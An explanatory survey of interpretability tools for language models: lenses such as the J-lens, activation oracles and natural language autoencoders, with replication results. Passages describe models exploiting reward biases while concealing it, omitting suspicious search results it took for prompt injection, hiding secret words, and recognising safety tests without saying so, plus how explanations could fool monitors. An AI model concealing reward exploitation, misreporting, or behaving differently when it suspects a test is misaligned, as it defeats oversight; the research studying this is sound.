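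On questions about state capitals, human and automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the output scored higher than human ones, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. The procedure favours the automatic descriptions, though, because the system writes several for each group and keeps the best-scoring one. Some automatic descriptions still scored poorly. For what activates the "say Austin" group, the automatic description scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67.

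This scoring method is close to the blind judging that a coverage study needs, since a model has to make predictions from a description alone. But it predicts a gradient-based estimate of influence, not the result of an intervention, and people still choose the number of groups by hand. The researchers tested the system on selected tasks, including prompts that lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, where intervening on some of the groups changed the model's behaviour. They did not measure how often the system explains randomly chosen text.

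For small open models, then, price is no longer a good reason to avoid tracing, describing and intervening on large samples. Language models could also do most of the judging if researchers checked their judgments against people's on part of the sample. However, the model writing the description and the model judging it may share the same general knowledge. Both would expect "Texas" to come between Dallas and Austin, so the judge might predict the interventions' effects correctly even if the description were useless. Researchers could measure how often this happens by using judges who see only the prompt, a comparison that matters more when the study is automated.

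## Reading intermediate concepts with the Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to build, largely because they have to connect each concept to whatever produced it. Lens methods skip those connections and convert the residual stream at one layer and token position into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. The list can show that "spider" is present partway through a forward pass, but not how the model arrived at it.

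The simplest method of this kind is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the stream h_l at an earlier layer l, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling step before the unembedding. The method works if the model stores "spider" in the middle layers along roughly the same direction it uses to output the word. This assumption is fair near the end of the network but poor earlier on. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out the colour of Mars, the logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in roughly the first 58% of the layers.

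### Averaging derivatives

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the way representations change between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by asking how a small change to the stream at layer l and position t would change the final layer at that position and every later one. The answer for one pair of positions is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one entry for each pair of coordinates. The lens uses the average of these tables:

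J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

The researchers averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix per layer, J_l, which they compute once and then apply to any prompt. If J_l were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts separates a concept from how the model uses it in one particular text. In the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8". Averaged across a thousand unrelated texts, the same change should mostly make the model more likely to say "spider" or related words.

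Including later positions helps because a model often retrieves a concept before using it. In the Michael Jordan example, "basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", but the model already represents the concept at that position. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

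An older alternative, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but each map is trained to match the model's final prediction. As a result, it tends to rank the answer above the intermediate concepts. On the Mars question, its top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, and "Mars" appeared lower in its list, if at all.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that m, the strength of "Mars" in a middle layer, is 1 in one text out of a thousand and 0 in the rest. The residual stream carries m unchanged to the last layer, and a later neuron also adds max(0, m − 0.5) to "red". In a regression across the texts, "red" rises by 0.5 when m goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of "red" with respect to m is 1 in the text about Mars and 0 in the other 999, because a tiny change in m doesn't activate the neuron in those texts. Its average is 0.001, whereas the derivative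 of "Mars" is 1 in every text.

The averaged derivative therefore mostly recovers what the residual stream contains now, while the regression also captures what later layers will compute from it. Nanda gives essentially the same explanation, arguing that an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the further processing that thinking about a concept would normally cause.

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known single-token intermediate. They measured how often the intermediate appeared among the top k words at any layer, for a range of k. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but substantial for translation, order of operations, rhymes and misspelled words. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token,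 which is reasonable for a method meant to find intermediate steps.

### Swapping the country that makes champagne

The prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne is Nanda's example, but many of Anthropic's test prompts have the same structure. To test whether the model uses an unspoken "France", researchers can replace it with "China" during the forward pass and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Beijing".

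Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China", and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. The swap is

c = V⁺ · h

h′ = h + V · (swap(c) − c)

The list c holds the amounts of the two concepts in the stream. If c is (5, 1), swapping makes it (1, 5), which removes four units of "France" and adds four of "China". The swap doesn't change the part of the stream at right angles to both vectors. Such swaps produced the success rates of 54 to 70% on two-step prompts.

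These results don't show whether another direction for "France" would have worked equally well. The researchers therefore computed a second direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the activations on prompts that implied the concept through different clues and subtracting the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

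| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The part that J-lens vectors could build | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The part of the direction that J-lens vectors could build typically explained only 10 to 15% of its variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the direction worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept in a form the lens could detect. This is strong evidence that the lens finds something the model uses to answer such questions.

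The researchers also tested whether the same swap would work across different questions. When they replaced the concept "France" with "China" in questions about France's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed to fit China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them with directions that don't match those for the number words. Overall, swaps failed most often when the original concept had been weak in the readout.

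### Arithmetic in more detail

The lens itself could have produced the sequence 21, 42, 49 in "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". To check, the researchers changed each value in Opus 4.5 without using the lens, by adding the difference between the average activations for two values of that intermediate result. Changing 21 affected the answer only around 71% of the way through the layers, changing 42 around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. This is roughly where each value had appeared in the lens readings.

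On Sonnet 4.5, they built an attribution graph for the same calculation, using J-lens vectors as nodes. Besides the three values, the graph contained a node for "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation. They tested this interpretation with swaps.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
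| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |
| 7 for another number | A different last sum | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |

In the first two rows, replacing different values with the same number, 63, led to different answers, so the two values must be different steps in the model's computation. Here, intervening on variables reveals part of the algorithm.

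The lens and the graph don't reveal the whole computation. The lens shows 21 only after the model has computed it, and swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to add 4 and 17 where the lens can't detect it. Most of the influence in the graph also passed through unlabeled remainder nodes.

### Bugs and suspicious search results

Readouts are more useful when a reader couldn't have guessed them from the prompt. When Sonnet 4.5 processed code containing an unmentioned bug, the J-lens returned "ERROR". When the model processed the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens returned words for the protein's biological function.

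The best example comes from a safety test of Opus 4.5. An automated auditor told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor sent back fake results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored them and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability.

It would be hard to tell from the reply alone why the model behaved this way. The readout on the search results included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". A prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model, so the readout suggests that the model took the results for an attack. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the model left the results out for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, but unlike the swaps above, this case study doesn't test it with an intervention. A natural next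 experiment would be to suppress "fake" and "injection" and see whether the model then discusses the results.

### How much of the model's activity the lens accounts for

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few such vectors with positive weights. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream beyond what random directions explained. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens produced almost nothing meaningful, and in the last few layers it mostly returned the next token.

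The 10% figure depends on how many J-lens vectors one allows. With no limit, they could probably rebuild any activation, because the vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, since a small part of each concept's direction produced most of the effect in the country swaps.

Much of what the J-lens vectors don't capture seems to be bookkeeping. When the researchers compared the lens with SAE features, excluding those that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the features in any layer lined up with a few J-lens vectors. The features that didn't line up included one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

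The lens can also miss information that the model is using. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

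Conversely, a word can appear in the readout without affecting the task. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the researchers had asked it to do. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

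To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Removing the directions harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

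*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a small pool of information that many specialised processes share. The lens's usefulness doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Nanda's review and other replications

Nanda found the evidence for a shared working memory compelling and considers the J-lens a useful but crude approximation of it. He reports that he and two junior researchers replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts instead of 1,000, though the individual results were more mixed.

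- The translation test replicated, both when the team read the intermediate and when it intervened. The misspelling test also replicated.
- The test with passages that evoke an unnamed concept scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success. The dataset accepted only one answer per passage, and related words ranked far above others.
- On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris that are linearly related.
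- Arithmetic and poetry failed to replicate. He thinks that errors by his team or the weaker model could explain this.

The result on two-step facts affects how to interpret the champagne prompt. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which was the evidence against a shortcut through general "Frenchness". That evidence is missing for Qwen, so the two models may answer similar questions by different algorithms, even if the lens finds "France" in both.

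*J-Lens* describes a less successful replication attempt on GPT-2, a much older model. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested, and using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly changed this. The J-lens isn't meant for predicting the answer, but the post reports that it also did worse on the task where, in theory, it should do better. Anthropic's researchers studied large models and say they don't know whether small ones have a similar workspace, so the J-lens may not be suited to a model like GPT-2.

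Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and to produce many false positives. He would not be surprised if it failed to help with any given investigation, though he says the same is true of basically every existing interpretability method. He sees it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about strange behaviour, which researchers then have to test with other methods. The prompt injection case impressed him because he would not have thought of that explanation himself.

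His team also found that Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean", appeared in Qwen's readout on ambiguous text, including crossword clues and lines of verse that looked like prose. Anthropic had not reported this. When the team steered the model away from these tokens, it more often missed puns and stopped rhyming. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of the health benefits of eggs.

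Nanda suggests that the tokens represent a decision to work out what the text means. If so, the lens would reveal a step of the algorithm as well as its variables. The evidence is preliminary. The team hand-picked the prompts because the tokens were prominent on them, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect, unlike steering against them.

### Longer concepts and clearer early layers

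The J-lens has one vector per token, so it returns only "phot" when the intermediate is "photosynthesis". Anthropic's researchers therefore built a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear, then derived a direction for the word from the average activation at the end of those passages. On 126 two-step prompts, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes returns the final answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does.

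*R-lens* describes a different improvement for the early layers. The errors in the J-lens probably build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens changes the backward pass in much the same way as RelP, the method that made gradient estimates far more accurate in GPT-2 Large. It treats the rescaling factor before each layer as a constant and simplifies the derivative of each neuron's activation function. When a neuron multiplies two quantities, ordinary gradients credit each of them with the whole product, so the R-lens splits the credit between them.

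The researchers scored the R-lens on five kinds of prompt with known intermediates: two-step facts, translation, passages evoking a concept, misspelled words and rhymes. At each layer, they checked whether the intermediate was among the lens's top ten words, then averaged over layers. The R-lens beat the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each type, and its lead grew with model size. They also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate on 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy the most on nearly all models.

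On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens found it at layer 14. The early layers therefore contain at least some readable concepts that the J-lens misses, which partly explains why those layers had seemed empty. But averaging over layers favors the lens that finds a concept earlier, even if both lenses eventually find it. *R-lens* acknowledges that its method is more useful for tracking when a concept appears than for detecting whether it appears at all.

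In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. They noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so applying it takes no more compute.

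According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++ lens reveals intermediate variables more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They give no figures in their short announcement and ask readers to treat its contents like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

Tests of whether a known intermediate appears in the top ten don't penalise false positives. Someone who looks at the top ten words in each of 25 layers could see up to 250 different words at a single position. A researcher who knows the answer is "Japan" can easily find it among them, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to decide which words matter.

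### What coverage means for a list of variables

To evaluate a readout, researchers need to ask how many of the variables the model uses appear in it, and how many of its words stand for such variables. They can't measure its coverage as they would for a circuit, because a readout isn't meant to explain a whole prediction.

The first question is hard to answer for ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of the variables in a forward pass. Researchers can answer it for prompts built around a known intermediate, but those are the favourable cases. They could easily have overlooked the character count that controlled the line breaks if nobody had designed a test for it.

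The second question is easier to answer. Researchers could pick random positions in ordinary text, choose words at random from the top of the readout, predict how swapping each word would change the model's output, and then make the swap. They could also swap words that rank low in the readout as a control. Anthropic's researchers say that the top words in the middle layers usually make sense, but that they have not measured how often. Even words that make sense would need testing, as the Spanish passage shows.

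Such a study would also have to allow for predictions that don't depend on the J-space. Removing the strongest J-lens directions changed most predictions on ordinary text much less than it changed answers to two-step questions. Suppose that removal changes the prediction at 20% of positions, and that the readout explains the change in 60% of those cases. The lens would then help to explain 12% of all predictions and fail to explain 8%. At the remaining 80% of positions, the model wouldn't be relying on anything the lens is designed to find, so explaining those predictions would require other methods.

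A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the eight legs belong to the spider. For a sentence about two people, the lens might return "angry" and "afraid" without showing which word applies to which person.

Finally, a readout can pass the swap test and still be of little use if it shows only concepts that readers could guess from the text. Readers can easily guess "spider" from the prompt about spinning webs, but few would guess "injection" from the reply about interpretability research. A coverage study could ask people who have seen only the text to list the concepts they expect, then count the readout words that they didn't list and that change the output as predicted when swapped.

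## Translating activations into sentences

Several groups have trained language models to take in another model's activations and describe them in prose, because sentences can express how concepts relate and a lens's list of words does not. Like a lens, this method reads out what an activation represents without showing the circuit that computed it. It also adds a source of error, because the describing model can write a convincing description of something that isn't in the activation.

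### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt that contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the placeholder:

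h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, whatever layer it came from. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model received before a conversation, such as what tone it was told to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

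The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned (trained further) to give hints about a secret word without saying it. From the activations, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four tests of this general kind, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three, even when the alternatives included clever prompting. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

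### Reading the activation or recovering the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. An oracle could roughly reconstruct that text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. The answer might be correct, but anyone who read the text could have given it.

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested an earlier version of the technique. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared a model given the activations with one given only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral 8B, the model given only the text was right 68% of the time, and the model given the activations 61%. In another experiment, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew rather than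 what the target model knew.

These results show only that the benchmarks couldn't distinguish the two explanations, so activations may still hold more. A better test uses facts that are in the model's weights but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, ran them on a sentence that gave only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without the oracle training. This is evidence that the oracles read some facts from the activations, but the fine-tuned models could answer such questions more than 80% of the time. Some of those facts may not have been in the activations at that point.

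Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, had less success on reasoning tasks. They gave Qwen3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then took activations from identical, neutral phrases that could appear in either version, so only the model's internal state could distinguish the two. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. In a separate test on varied problems, about half of its answers were vague or generic.

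In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the vagueness to the training questions, many of which an oracle could hardly answer from activations. They wrote new questions about a model's later reasoning and gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers. These and smaller changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The researchers still call the gain in capability marginal.

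They also argue that some of the poor results came from a bias towards answering "No". On one test for flattery of the user's opinions, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" separated the two kinds of case fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The bias can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had got an AUC of only 0.60 on their own version of the task.

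Oracles' answers come with no measure of how likely they are to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate this. For free-text answers, the best was to ask twenty times and measure how often the answers agreed. In a similar test by Bauer and colleagues, requiring 80% agreement among ten answers raised accuracy on secret words from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases met the requirement. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. When Jakkli and colleagues asked for the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up every time, even when the right answer was −8369.

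### From activation to text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that avoids this requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate code is a passage of English instead of a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the target model.

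1. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens without seeing the original text.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only z and produces a vector, AR(z), that should match h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes an explanation more likely if it led to a good reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance recovered,

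FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is perfect.

L does not require z to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagines what a language model would be attending to at the end of a text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

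The two copies might still have developed a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden meanings. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### How informative the explanations are

Training made the explanations more useful on five tests with known answers, such as whether a reader could infer a user's occupation. Some gains were small, and Opus 4.6's NLA rose only from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A model with the full transcript would probably score high on all five, so the tests show that training helped but don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the transcript.

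Investigations of strange behaviour provide better evidence on that point. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found some.

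Researchers can also use an NLA to intervene on the target model. They edit an explanation, reconstruct a vector from each version, and add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. For the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes elsewhere in the explanation. Opus 4.6 then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the samples.

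That result might only show that the edit promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the explanations to describe a penalty for even numbers, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit didn't name any particular answer. The explanation had identified something that influenced the choice. However, the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

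The researchers also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was exploiting them. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

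Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. When auditors could search just the collection that contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

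The choice of layer also made the task easier. The researchers trained this NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the concept that connected them. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

### Unspoken signs that a model suspects a test

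Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Developers can look for signs of suspicion in what the model writes, but a model can suspect a test without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, the model declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

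To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. The grading model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 explanations.

| Setting | Share with signs of awareness |
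|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never voiced suspicion. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so they were probably false alarms. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

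The percentages depend heavily on the rule. If every explanation had the same independent chance p of triggering the grader, the share of flagged transcripts would be

1 − (1 − p)^50

and a share of 26% would correspond to a p of only about 0.6%. The researchers accordingly treat the rates as a way to compare settings, not as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

There is no direct record of a model's beliefs to compare the readout with, so the researchers checked whether the readout changed when it should. One check was the gap in measured awareness between tests and real use. For another, they took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't, and used it to steer the model. Across six evaluations, adding this vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. They also had Claude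 rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) replies that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. This objection is stronger against the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts than against the steering experiment, whose vector came from an explicit statement about testing. But the steering experiment mainly shows that an NLA can detect the idea of a test once researchers have added it. The evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.6 often represents something closely related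 to being tested. It does not establish whether that representation amounts to a belief or whether it changed what the model did.

A low rate is also weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, and the explanations didn't mention a test even right next to the model's statements that it was being tested.

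### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

NLA explanations often contain plain errors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the example of a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The paper's NLA, trained on Qwen3-8B, correctly described an event promoting Korean but wrongly placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

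Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern in Opus 4.6's NLA too. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers describe the overall rate of false claims as substantial, and it stayed about the same as training improved the reconstruction.

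Šekrst and Geld explain why better reconstruction might not help. An explanation can identify the right activation while being wrong about what that activation does. Suppose an explanation describes an activation as occurring around words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about vocabulary alone. A false claim about the model's purpose would then score as well as a true one, provided it led to a similar vector.

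A test by the NLA researchers fits this account. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so the reconstructor seems to respond to how closely a claim relates to the text as well as to whether it is true. The researchers tested only claims about the text, though claims about what the model was thinking matter most.

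*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out explanations that mislead human readers. For example, if the verbalizer swapped "reward" and "penalty" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a human reader would get the meaning backwards. This is why the paraphrasing and translation tests were necessary.

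He also measured how much the explanations help a reader. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, he wrote true accounts and close but false alternatives, and had a language model pick out the true ones. On his scale, 0% is that model's performance with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's explanations, and 92 to 100% with the transcript. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing which accounts of that conversation were true.

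A transcript has the advantage on questions about its own contents, so Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. A simple linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each one with a false alternative and reconstructing the activation again. Of 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, only about 2% clearly affected the reconstruction when replaced. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. Masking the main content words ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing didn't, which suggests that the gist of the text accounts for most of the reconstruction score.

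### Looking for reasoning in a single pass

The hardest case for these methods is reasoning that never appears in the text. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, had models answer competition maths problems without writing any working, and applied NLAs to the last token before the answer. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Of the explanations for those 45, 76% contained at least a hint of reasoning that could have led to the answer, but only 16% contained something resembling a chain of thought. Of the explanations for the 78 wrong answers, 14% contained such a hint and only one contained something resembling a chain of thought.

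The hints may not come from the model's reasoning. A verbalizer that has recovered the problem and the likely answer could invent a plausible method, and this would be easier when the answer is right. To test whether reconstruction could detect invented explanations, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake ones from the problem statements alone. The activation could be reconstructed as well from the best of ten fakes as from the real explanation.

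They also varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup. For all three NLAs they tested, always guessing the average activation across the different prices gave a smaller error than the NLA's reconstruction. This can happen even when FVE is high, because the price may account for very little of the total variance. Suppose activations across all kinds of text have a variance of 100, and changing the price accounts for only 2 of it. An NLA that recovers 70% of the variance has an average squared error of 30, while always guessing the average for that problem gives an error of 2. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 can therefore capture topic and style well but miss the details of a calculation. Gemma's NLA did recover some of the difference between prices.

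These critical experiments used open models much smaller than Opus 4.6, whose NLA may do better. Hu and Greenblatt think some of the weaknesses might disappear with lower reconstruction error, and that small models may not do much interesting reasoning in a single forward pass.

### Replies and repairs

There is now fairly direct evidence that NLAs do more than recover the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave the same prompt to three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. The same NLA, with no further training, produced three different answers. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from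 those of fine-tuned copies and verbalized the difference, which revealed the secret word for most copies. However, a secret word deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than an ordinary intermediate step.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate reading NLA explanations of its activations than reading the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the information from the text without an NLA, and the verbalizer might have made some of the inferences itself. Even so, the explanations contained information that ordinary questioning of Qwen didn't bring out.

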